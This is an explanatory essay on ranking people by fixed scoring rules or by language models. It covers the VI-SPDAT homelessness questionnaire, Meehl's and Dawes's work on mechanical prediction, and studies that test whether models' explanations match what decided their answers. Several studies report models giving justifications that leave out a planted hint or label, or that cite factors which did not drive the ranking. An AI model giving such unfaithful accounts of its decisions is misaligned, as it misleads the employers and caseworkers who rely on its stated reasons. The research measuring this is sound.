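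The test also covers only complaints that are true. In Rastogi's pilot, the input refuted 32% of complaints, and the test can't be applied to these because there is no missing fact to supply. That rate was nearly the same whether the model volunteered the complaint or was asked for it.

Rastogi's rule for extracting the chosen option from each response initially returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses that a second rule could check. For instance, when a response chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and then ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice. Rastogi corrected this before calculating the results above. Without the correction, six comparisons would have passed instead of four.

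These results settle very little. The six models are small and come from about three independent families, and every question comes from one dataset. The missing-fact sentences also differed from the irrelevant ones in how predictable their wording was. In the third of cases where the two were most alike, the main odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00, which could be chance. A deeper problem is that the second answer is a new decision, so a model might respond to a newly supplied fact even if its absence had played no part in the original rejection. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the first choice.

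### Working out the weights from many answers

Another approach ignores the justifications at first and works out what the model responds to. In the hiring experiment described earlier, Hoffmann and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.0 Flash by fitting a weighted sum to its scores:

score = baseline + (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + … + error

This is a linear regression, and a small example shows why it works. Suppose experience, skills and availability can each be 0 or 1, and the model in effect weights them at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Of the eight possible applicants, the four with high experience score 0.7 on average and the four with low experience score 0.3. The difference, 0.4, is the weight on experience. Skills and availability cancel out because both groups contain the same mix of them, which is why the attributes have to vary independently. In real CVs, people with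 more experience tend to have more skills too, so the difference would combine the effects of both.

An employer who knows how much weight a model gives each factor can compare those weights with the model's stated reasons. If the model repeatedly gives experience as a reason but its weight on experience is close to zero, the stated reasons don't describe what decided the ranking.

Hoffmann and colleagues quote a few of Gemini's justifications to help interpret its weights. When a freelancer wanted part-time work and the client wanted full-time, Gemini said the schedule was negotiable. This fits the weight, since the mismatch lowered the score by only 0.09 points on average, which could be chance. When a freelancer's daily rate was below the client's offer, Gemini said a low rate might indicate limited experience. Low rates did lower the score, so the justification cites a real factor. But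 each profile already stated the freelancer's years of experience, so the weight can't show whether Gemini inferred inexperience from the rate. The researchers didn't measure how often the justifications matched the weights overall.

Weights can also reveal influences that cancel out on average. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man had almost no average effect on scores for software developers, although women's names lowered the score on average for writers of search-engine content. When Hoffmann and colleagues let the weights for developers differ by group, a lack of experience lowered scores by 0.07 points less for men with Arabic names than for men with European names, and having no reputation on the platform lowered them by 0.07 points more. These differences are small, about 3% and 6% of the respective penalties. But a justification that cited the missing reputation would be true,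 and would name a factor that mattered, without revealing that it counted for more because of the name.

Gemini's weights shifted when it ranked profiles side by side, so "rejected for lack of experience" could accurately explain a profile's low score but not its low rank. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that attributes with little effect on a score can become tie-breakers between similar candidates, which might explain why gender and ethnicity gained weight. They call this analysis preliminary. The exact wording of the ranking task is also unclear, because their appendix prints the scoring prompt where the ranking prompt should be.

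Regression describes a model's habits across thousands of cases, and something else may have decided any particular score.

### Stated importance against measured importance

A researcher can ask the model to put a number on each factor instead of giving its reasons in prose, and then check the numbers. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* for record matching, where a model decides whether two records describe the same thing, such as two shops' listings for one camera. This is a yes-or-no decision rather than a ranking, but explaining it poses much the same problem. The study tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets.

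With each verdict, the model scored how much each field, such as brand or price, had contributed. The researchers compared these scores with those from post-hoc methods, which edit the records and rerun the model to find which edits change the verdict. They then removed the fields scored as most important, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and measured how accurate the model's verdicts remained. If the importance scores are right, accuracy should drop sharply early on. The table gives the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where lower is better.

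| Source of the importance scores | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, plain prompt | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| The model, reasoning step by step | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| The model, after ten worked examples | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| LEMON, a post-hoc method | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CERTA, a post-hoc method | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The models were bad at identifying which fields affected their output, and step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The measure favors the post-hoc methods, because they find important fields by editing records and it scores them by removing fields. Still, the gap between those methods and the models' own answers is large, and it is about as large for the two leading commercial models as for Llama.

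The importance scores also changed with the wording of the request. Across prompts, Kendall's tau between Claude's orders of importance averaged 0.31 to 0.37. ChatGPT-5 was more consistent, at 0.61 to 0.66. Some of this variation could reflect real differences in which fields the models relied on under each prompt.

Teofili and colleagues also asked for counterfactuals, meaning changes to a record that would reverse the verdict. Anyone can test a counterfactual. If a model's counterfactual is that D would have ranked above A with experience of 0.7, the employer can edit the file and rerun the ranking. Of the whole-field changes Claude proposed, 79% to 83% reversed its verdict, depending on the prompt. CERTA's changes reversed the verdict 100% of the time, as expected, because it keeps trying changes until one works.

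Post-hoc methods use many tokens because they run so many trials. The researchers' own method, ELLMER, asks the model which fields mattered and runs the post-hoc tests only on those. Its results were almost as good as those of the full tests, and it used far fewer tokens. So a model's account of its own decision can help in choosing what to test even when it is too unreliable to accept.

### Reasons that follow a label

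Experimenters sometimes know the hidden influence because they planted it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged which of two summaries was better. Labels attributed each summary to either a language model or an older program. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win and only the labels could distinguish them.

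The researchers swapped the labels, collected a verdict, then revealed the correct labels and asked again. Judges that gave a direct verdict with a short explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. The rate was little different, at 76% to 82%, for judges that first assessed the summaries on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Judges that worked from the locked notes described earlier changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. The summaries stayed the same throughout, so an explanation of the new verdict that discusses only their merits leaves out what prompted the change.

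The labels may explain only part of the effect. When the direct judges saw swapped labels from the start, their verdicts barely moved towards the summary that the labels favoured. Being told of a correction may itself have prompted them to answer differently. The locked notes also look better partly because those judges, when they saw no labels, declared 82% to 94% of equal pairs a tie, which left them no preference to reverse. The direct judges almost never declared a tie on such pairs.

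A second experiment padded one summary with redundant text. For the direct judges, 30% to 55% of explanations used language that matched the padding, for instance by treating extra length as extra detail. The share was higher for judges that worked through the four criteria, at 48% to 70%, and lowest for those with locked notes, at 15% to 26%. It seems that a list of criteria can give a model more opportunities to include a false justification. These shares come from an automatic comparison of wording, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the order of the three groups is more informative than the exact values.

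The paper's result that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 when labels appeared, even if the verdict stayed the same, is hard to believe. On the paper's scale, 0 means identical and 1 means opposite, which puts unrelated texts at 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score much lower than 0.5, and in the padding experiment the direct judges' explanations changed by only 0.14 to 0.18.

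### Do these tests suit language models?

Most of these experiments change the input and watch the output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. Theirs is an opinion paper with no experiments, but its objections are specific. They hold that the tests rely on three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020:

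- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single run proves nothing, because a language model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice. That is a good reason to repeat the test, as Matton and colleagues did by running each nursing question 100 times.

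On the second, they point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a model may treat two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. Rastogi's irrelevant sentence shows that this concern is justified. It also shows how an experimenter can address it, by measuring how much a meaningless edit changes the answer and comparing that with the effect of the meaningful edit.

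The third is the most serious, because it casts doubt on what deleting part of the input can show. A model may still call a review positive after every word that expressed an opinion has been deleted, because it relies on its general knowledge. Deletion also produces unnatural text, which can make a model behave oddly or refuse to answer. These problems are more likely to affect the study by Teofili and colleagues than the nursing example, where both versions of the question were ordinary English.

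Factors that aren't independent cause a further problem. In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family applied for public housing in the United States with assets above the limit and a home they could have lived in. Either fact alone barred them. A language model explained that their assets were too high, which was one of the real grounds for the refusal. But if an experimenter lowered only the assets, the family would still be refused, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that assets had no effect. The mistake is easy to see here because the rules are known. When a language model makes the decision itself, nobody could tell a redundant reason like this from an invented one without changing both facts together.

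So if editing a factor changes the answer more than an irrelevant edit does, that is fairly good evidence that the factor matters. The lack of any change is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions, and suggest treating them as arguments for a person to weigh. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so employers still need a way to test for faithfulness.

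### Can explanations predict what a model will do next?

One way to test an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a predictor a model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and asked it to predict the same model's answer to a related question. Explanations from every model in the study improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

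The paper also reports the gain as a share of the errors there were to correct:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they correct 10 of every 30 errors, a normalised gain of 33%. The gains in the study ranged from 11% to 36.5%. They persisted with different predictors and different prompts, and when the model's step-by-step reasoning replaced the explanation it gives to users. Very weak models gave weaker explanations, but above a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations weren't consistently better.

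This is evidence that explanations carry information about how a model decides. But other language models made the predictions, and a recruiter might not learn as much from the same text. Rastogi cites a 2024 study in which people made the predictions and the explanations were an imprecise guide, though a later study contradicts this.

An explanation can also help people predict a model's rankings without being faithful. Suppose a model ranks older applicants higher but always cites experience. Older applicants usually have more experience, so a recruiter who believed the explanation would predict most of the rankings correctly. The predictions would fail for a 50-year-old who had just changed careers.

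In the hint experiment, predictors did better when they saw only the answers. Luo and colleagues calculated the same normalised gain before applying their remedy, and it was −0.08 for Qwen3.5-9B, which could be chance, and −0.19 for Gemma 4 12B. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Luo and colleagues chose questions where a hint had changed the answer, and the explanations seldom mentioned the hint. Explanations can help on average and still mislead when something improper decided the result.

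Average faithfulness varies a great deal. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), asked models for explanations that could be checked by running the model again, such as a counterfactual or a list of the words that mattered. Faithfulness depended so heavily on the model and the dataset that the paper concluded such explanations can't generally be trusted. It saw no reason to trust free-form prose more. Most justifications of a ranking are free-form prose, which is harder to check.

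## How do fixed rules go wrong?

A fixed rule's explanation needs none of these tests, because the arithmetic decides the order. But the order can still be wrong, even if it is repeatable and fully explained. For example, ranking job applicants alphabetically would be repeatable and easy to explain, but useless for hiring. People who study questionnaires distinguish reliability, whether a measure gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures what its makers intended.

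### Weights and missing values

The employer in the running example gave experience a weight of 0.5, skills 0.3 and availability 0.2. If a colleague weighted skills and experience equally, at 0.4 each, A's score would fall from 0.68 to 0.66 and D's would rise from 0.66 to 0.68, putting D in second place. A and D already tie when experience has a weight of 0.45 and skills 0.35. B stays first and C last throughout. The employer can be fairly confident about B, but second place depends on a difference in weights so small that hardly anyone could justify it.

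Now suppose the original weights apply but A's file doesn't give availability. A program that treats the blank as zero gives A 0.58, which is below C's 0.61, and A drops from second to last. There are other ways to fill the gap:

| Treatment of A's availability | A's score | A's place |
|---|---|---|
| True value, 0.5 | 0.68 | Second |
| Blank counts as zero | 0.58 | Last |
| Blank replaced by the other applicants' average, 0.7 | 0.72 | Second |
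| Availability ignored, other weights scaled up | 0.725 | Second |

The last two treatments rank A correctly but give A too high a score, and applicants can gain by leaving out bad news. C's availability is only 0.2. If C left it blank, C would score 0.73 with the average or 0.71 with the scaled-up weights, and would move from last to second.

### Missed synonyms, cliffs and double counting

Lexical matching can give a candidate no credit for a fact that is in the file. Suppose the job requires phlebotomy, the drawing of blood. A's CV mentions taking blood from 30 patients a day but never uses the word "phlebotomy", so A scores zero for that requirement. C's CV contains the phrase "no experience of phlebotomy", and C scores because the word appears. Search researchers call A's problem vocabulary mismatch. A list of synonyms helps A if somebody thought to include "taking blood", but C still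 gets credit for experience that the CV says C lacks.

Thresholds can turn a tiny difference in the facts into a large difference in the result. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) describes how the VI-SPDAT, the homelessness questionnaire mentioned earlier, scores single adults from 0 to 17. A score of 0 to 3 leads to no housing recommendation, 4 to 7 to rapid rehousing (short-term help with housing costs), and 8 or more to permanent supportive housing. The form itself, *Vulnerability Index* (OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions, 2015), gives one point to anyone aged 60 or older. So if a 59-year-old and a 60-year-old give identical answers worth seven points on the other questions, the rule recommends temporary help for the first and a permanent home for the second. Phasing the age point in gradually would make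 this jump smaller, but somebody would still score just below 8 and be recommended only temporary help.

A rule can also count the same thing twice under different names. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Denver chose a new police bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers cared about stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. They couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers advising them proposed equal ones. But when ballistics experts rated the bullets, the ratings for the two risks were almost perfectly correlated. The nominally equal weights therefore gave about two thirds of the total to what was nearly a single property. Denver may have been content with that, and the chosen bullet was better than the old one in all three respects.

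Double counting can distort the ranking of the four applicants more. Suppose the employer adds a criterion called seniority, with the same weight as experience, and everyone's seniority score equals their experience score. When the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, A scores 0.72, C 0.71, B 0.70 and D 0.61. B falls from first to third, and C rises from last to second.

### False answers

A fixed rule adds up the values in the record, even if they are false. If C claimed an availability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, C would score 0.69 and overtake A. Publishing the formula lets applicants check the result, but it also makes false claims like this easier, because applicants can see which answers earn points.

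People sometimes give inaccurate answers that lower their own ranking. The VI-SPDAT asks about drug use, mental health and trauma, and reporting problems raises the score. Wilkey and colleagues review evidence that people tend to under-report these problems because they are embarrassed, see their situation differently, or find the questions incriminating. Services had also taught them to hide problems. One assessor in a Minnesota study recalled that staff used to tell people not to have any problems if they wanted a place, and now asked them to be "super honest". Someone who followed the old advice would rank below a person with the same needs who knew it had changed.

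### When a new applicant reorders the others

Adding an option can change the order of the options already there. This is rank reversal, and it depends on how the rule puts different criteria on a common scale. A widespread method, min–max normalisation, sets the lowest value among the current options to 0 and the highest to 1:

normalised value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

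Suppose the employer applies this to the applicants' scores before weighting them. Then a fifth applicant, E, applies with no experience and 0.5 for both skills and availability.

| Applicant | Score before E applies | Score after E applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| E | – | 0.14 |

When E applies, D moves from last of four to second of five, even though E comes last and nobody else's file has changed. Before E applied, D had the least experience and so scored 0 for it. E lowers the bottom of the scale, so D's 0.5 now counts for more than half of the maximum.

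The rule still gives the same order for the same data, but the data now includes every other applicant's file. A weighted score avoids this dependence only if its scale is fixed in advance, as it was in the original example. Standardising has the same weakness when the average and spread are calculated from the current applicants.

### The evidence for simple rules

Despite these many ways to fail, simple rules have done well against people. Psychologists have studied this comparison since the 1950s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares two ways of combining the same kind of data. One is clinical prediction, in which a person thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, and the other is mechanical prediction, in which an equation or other formal procedure produces the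 decision.

Paul Meehl started the debate with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. As Dawes summarises it, Meehl reviewed studies that used test scores, grades and ratings of recommendation letters to predict outcomes such as how faculty would rate new PhDs. Statistical models with weights fitted to past cases predicted better than experts. Eleven years later, Meehl knew of only one study in which experts had predicted better, and another psychologist soon disputed that study.

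Dawes asked whether the weights even had to be good. At the University of Oregon, he compared the admissions committee's ratings of graduate students with later faculty ratings and found a correlation of 0.19. A model with fitted weights for test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 when tested on new cases. Weighting the three equally gave 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings, but other studies had similar results. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

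| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

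Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only the direction of each criterion, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. On average, even these weights did at least as well as the judges. Before applying equal or random weights, they standardised the criteria, because adding a raw test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make no sense.

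Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

According to Dawes, fitted weights need about 15 to 20 past cases per criterion before they beat equal weights. An employer with three criteria would need 45 to 60 earlier hires whose performance was known, and few employers filling one post have that many.

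Dawes was measuring correlations over many cases, and these barely change when the weights move a little. Two applicants with nearly equal scores can still swap places, as A and D did in the example when the weights changed slightly. Equal weights also put D above A, giving B 0.80, D 0.73, A 0.63 and C 0.50.

Later reviews support Meehl, but less dramatically. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. According to Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 136 studies, and the clinician did better in no more than 5% of them. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental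 health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

### What the formula doesn't contain

In these studies, fixed rules outperformed clinicians, students and admissions committees. None of the studies tested a language model, so Meehl's and Grove's results are not evidence that a weighted score ranks better than a current model does. The results also apply only where the outcome is measurable and a higher value on each criterion is better whatever the other values are. The second condition fails when an employer wants experienced applicants but not overqualified ones.

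Critics objected that averaging across judges hides the best ones. In the study of psychiatric patients, 5 of 29 clinicians beat equal weights, though none beat fitted weights. Others pointed out that the rules don't predict very well either. A dean told Dawes that the rule's correlation of 0.4, against the committee's 0.2, was no help because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that much of the rest may be impossible to predict.

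The strongest objection to using fixed rules in hiring is that they can miss rare, decisive facts. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts, with good reason, that a professor will go to the cinema because of his habits. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula. This doesn't conflict with Dawes's claim that no study had shown people to be superior, because that claim covers only cases where the person and the formula have the same codable information. If B's cover letter mentions that B's licence is suspended until next year, B still scores 0.75. The employer could add a filter for suspended licences, but only after thinking of the possibility.

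However, people see broken-leg exceptions too often. Dawes argues that memorable exceptions ("I knew someone once who...") persuade people far more than statistics from many cases. He describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that gave up a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor the formula's author knew of any judge who had done better. A formula's absurd mistakes are easier to spot than a clinician's, which usually look reasonable at the time. Dawes suggests that clinicians keep a record of their own predictions. An employer could similarly record every decision to overrule the score and check later how many were justified.

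### The VI-SPDAT

The VI-SPDAT is probably the most thoroughly criticised fixed rule for ranking people. OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions released it in 2013, and it spread quickly because US communities had to adopt a standard way of deciding who needed housing most. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports its use in over a thousand communities in North America. It is a short interview that staff can give with little training, and nearly all its points come from people's own answers.

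The VI-SPDAT always gives the same answers the same score, but people's answers often change when they take it again. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (2018) used the records of 1,495 people in a Midwestern county. The researchers' summary, Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018), reports that 89% of those who took it twice got a different total the second time. That figure includes changes of a single point, though a single point can decide which kind of housing a person gets. Some people's circumstances had no doubt changed between interviews.

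A larger study in Utah compared the VI-SPDAT with the SPDAT, a longer assessment done by staff with more training. According to NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), a summary by a housing advocacy group, consistency among the questions was poor for the VI-SPDAT and good for the SPDAT. For both tools, repeat scores agreed better when the same person did the interview. Agreement fell most between six months and a year, and many agencies reassess people only once a year.

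Validity is harder to judge because nobody has an independent measure of vulnerability. Researchers have mostly checked whether high scorers are more likely to become homeless again. In the Midwestern county, total scores didn't significantly predict this, and some answers had the opposite of the expected relationship, with a health condition going along with lower vulnerability. A study of the youth version found that scores did predict it. But high scorers are supposed to get the most supportive housing, which keeps people housed, so even an accurate score could show little connection with later homelessness. Petry, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness*, warn that administrative data of this kind can't provide a formal test of validity. This also limits what we can conclude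 from Pokharel and colleagues' finding that a language model's ranking of households disagreed with the VI-SPDAT's, since the error may be in the questionnaire.

The most serious criticism is about race. Wilkey and colleagues analysed assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington between 2014 and 2018. On average, people of colour scored lower than white people. White single adults also qualified for permanent supportive housing at a higher rate, but white families did not. Race predicted the answers on 11 of the 16 subscales, and most of those 11 covered problems that white people were more likely to report. The gap came from which hardships the questions asked about and who was willing to disclose them, not from any points given for race.

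A group's lower average score doesn't prove bias, because the group might be less vulnerable. Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate*, tested this with 57,767 records from Utah. People of colour, men, older adults and veterans all received lower scores than their counterparts, even though older adults get an extra point at 60. Yet people of colour had one of the highest rates of return to shelters when they received no housing, which suggests the scores understated their need. Such mistakes matter because people without a housing voucher returned to a shelter after a median of 28 days, compared with 1,522 days for those in permanent supportive housing.

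OrgCode defended the VI-SPDAT by saying that communities were misusing it. The form was meant as a first screen to show who should get the full SPDAT, but some communities let the score alone decide who was housed. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) reports that OrgCode gave this as a reason when it announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out. OrgCode also noted that some communities had used the free form without proper training, and complained that evaluators had never consulted the tool's makers. Misuse explains why one unreliable point could matter so much, but it doesn't explain the racial gap, which Rehn also found in the full SPDAT.

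Moses and Oliva, writing for the National Alliance to End Homelessness, still consider the VI-SPDAT better in one respect than having no standard process. Caseworkers could otherwise have complete discretion, and a person's chance of getting a home could depend largely on which caseworker they got.

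## How do the two compare on the same cases?

In *Street-Level AI* (August 2025), Pokharel and colleagues gave language models people's answers to the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire used by homelessness services in St. Louis, and compared the models' rankings with those based on VI-SPDAT scores. They could do this because the services had kept the answers as well as the scores. The assessments dated from 2021 to 2024 and covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Each group has its own version of the questionnaire, with 35 questions for single adults, 54 for families and 41 for young people. Local services also used a second points system, the 25-question Risk/Medical Frailty Score.

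### Ranking homeless households

The answers were confidential, so the researchers chose two small models they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model read two households' answers and chose one household for transitional housing, which provides a longer stay and a case manager. The other would get emergency shelter. The researchers asked about 40% of the possible pairs, then used Rank Centrality, the random-walk method described earlier, to turn the choices into a ranking. They ran the procedure twice, which gave two rankings per model.

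The table shows Spearman's rho between each model's two runs, and between each run and the VI-SPDAT points.

| Group | Llama, between runs | DeepSeek, between runs | Llama and the points | DeepSeek and the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

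The models' rankings differed from the points ranking, and each model also ranked the same households inconsistently. Ranking by points involves some chance too, because many households have the same total. But when the researchers broke the ties at random ten times, rho between the resulting rankings never fell below 0.98. That figure doesn't account for the changes in people's answers described earlier.

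A model that disagrees with itself can't agree closely with anything else. As a rough guide, if two runs correlate at 0.25, neither can be expected to correlate with the points at more than the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. Dividing by this limit estimates what the correlation would be without the random variation:

corrected correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(correlation between runs)

For Llama's first ranking of single adults, this gives −0.18 / 0.50, or about −0.36. For DeepSeek's first ranking of families, it gives about 0.41. So random variation probably hid a moderate tendency for Llama to rank households with more points lower and for DeepSeek to rank them higher. Llama's tendency is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval excludes zero for five of its six rankings.

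The researchers also used a regression to find which answers went with a high or low rank. The most influential answers were mostly different in the two runs, and some that appeared in both had opposite effects. For instance, living in a car moved families slightly in one direction in Llama's first ranking and more strongly in the other direction in its second. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest influences. Some of the other influential answers, such as "boyfriend's house", were probably rare, which would make their estimated effects unstable however the model ranked people.

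### Who received housing

Caseworkers didn't have to follow the points exactly, so their decisions give us a second way to compare the rankings. The records show which households later received intensive help, meaning rapid rehousing, transitional housing or permanent supportive housing. Pokharel and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each ranking predicted this. AUC is the chance that a random household that got intensive help ranks above a random household that didn't, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

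For single adults, 68 of whom got intensive help, the AUC was 0.69 for the VI-SPDAT, about 0.62 for both Llama rankings, 0.60 for the frailty score and about 0.52 for DeepSeek. The VI-SPDAT's lead over Llama may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap a good deal (0.62 to 0.76 for the VI-SPDAT, 0.54 to 0.69 for Llama's first ranking). For families and young people, no ranking did much better than chance. The highest AUC was 0.57, for the frailty score among young people.

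This test favours the VI-SPDAT points, because caseworkers were supposed to use them. A high AUC partly shows that staff followed the rule, and it would be just as high if the rule were bad. The low figures for families and young people aren't necessarily caused by poor ranking, because who gets a home depends heavily on which homes are free that week, and none of the rankings included that information.

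### Two goals and two right orders

The prompt may explain much of the disagreement with the VI-SPDAT. It described the two kinds of housing and stated that transitional housing was scarce and that researchers could predict which households would need help again within two years. But it didn't mention the VI-SPDAT or tell the model to follow the local policy of putting the most vulnerable household first.

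Suppose household X has an 80% chance of becoming homeless again if it goes to a shelter and 70% if it gets transitional housing. For household Y, the chances are 50% and 20%. X is more vulnerable, so the local policy would give X the transitional housing. But the housing would reduce Y's risk by 30 percentage points and X's by only 10, so someone who wanted to prevent as much homelessness as possible would choose Y. A model told only to decide which household to prioritise could reasonably pick either.

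Another experiment in *Street-Level AI* suggests that models often follow the second goal. The researchers gave eight other models ten pairs of households from an earlier study of 458 members of the public. When shown only the predicted risks, all but GPT-3.5 favoured the households with the lower risk. If Llama 3 8B followed the same goal, that would explain its negative correlation with the points, but nobody tested it on these pairs. Caseworkers may also have mixed the two goals. Earlier research by three of the same authors found that caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it.

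So a low correlation with the VI-SPDAT isn't an error rate, because the researchers didn't tell the models to apply the official points. Finding out which ranking is better requires choosing a goal and measuring the relevant outcome. If the goal is to house the most vulnerable, that outcome is how often households return to homelessness when they receive no housing. If the goal is to prevent the most homelessness, it is the difference housing makes, which requires comparing similar households with and without it. Allocating some of the places by lottery would be the cleanest way to make that comparison.

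An employer can tell which method is better only from cases where the two disagree. Suppose the employer's weighted score ranks the four applicants B, A, D, C and a model ranks them B, D, A, C. If there is one vacancy, B gets the job either way, so B's performance can't show which method is better. To find out which method ranked A and D correctly, the employer would have to hire both and compare their work.

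### The same households with a new prompt

The 2025 study's most striking result, that the models couldn't reproduce their own rankings, did not hold when the set-up changed. In the June 2026 follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel and colleagues ranked the same households with the same Llama model, a newer DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5 7B. This time, the prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even after receiving help. It also allowed ties and asked for a short justification. The researchers set the models to choose words with very little randomness.

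Kendall's tau between Llama's two runs was now 0.90 for single adults, 0.88 for families and 0.92 for young people. The earlier figures of 0.25, 0.13 and 0.20 were rho, which is usually higher than tau for the same pair of rankings, so the improvement is larger than it looks. Each run still covered only about 40% of the pairs, so incomplete comparisons can't have caused the earlier instability. The improvement must have come from the new prompt, the lower randomness or both. The researchers had revised their prompts repeatedly to improve consistency and found that asking for a brief explanation helped.

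The model occasionally gave reasons that favored the household it had just ranked lower. To settle such cases, the researchers had a second model read the whole answer and extract a final decision.

The follow-up doesn't report how well the new rankings agree with the VI-SPDAT, even though the researchers had every household's score. The correlations of −0.20 to 0.22 therefore apply only to two small models from 2024 that were given a vague instruction. A current model with a clear instruction might agree with the VI-SPDAT much more closely. But even a clear instruction can tell the model to rank households by something the VI-SPDAT doesn't add up, such as the probability of needing services again.

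### Reworded résumés

When résumés are written to have a known correct order, ranking errors can be counted directly. Chen and Xiao ran BM25 and TF-IDF, as well as the six small models described earlier, on the résumés of their 102 synthetic candidates. They wanted to know whether the result of a comparison would change if the wording changed but the qualifications did not.

They produced every résumé in five forms:

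- the original, with bullet points
- a wordier version with redundant summaries
- a version in paragraphs
- a version in the polished style of AI writing
- a version with the jumbled text that programs often produce when they extract a résumé from a file

A program then checked that each new version kept the required facts and added no skills, and 505 of the 510 passed. Each system scored every résumé separately.

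In the table, validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate got the higher score. The flip rate is the share of comparisons whose result changed after rewording. Kendall's tau measures how closely the rankings before and after rewording agree.

| System | Validity | Flip rate | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.488 | 0.040 | 0.992 |
| TF-IDF | 0.476 | 0.052 | 0.979 |
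| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 0.296 | 0.755 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.644 | 0.414 | 0.630 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 0.311 | 0.732 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.377 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 0.285 | 0.762 |

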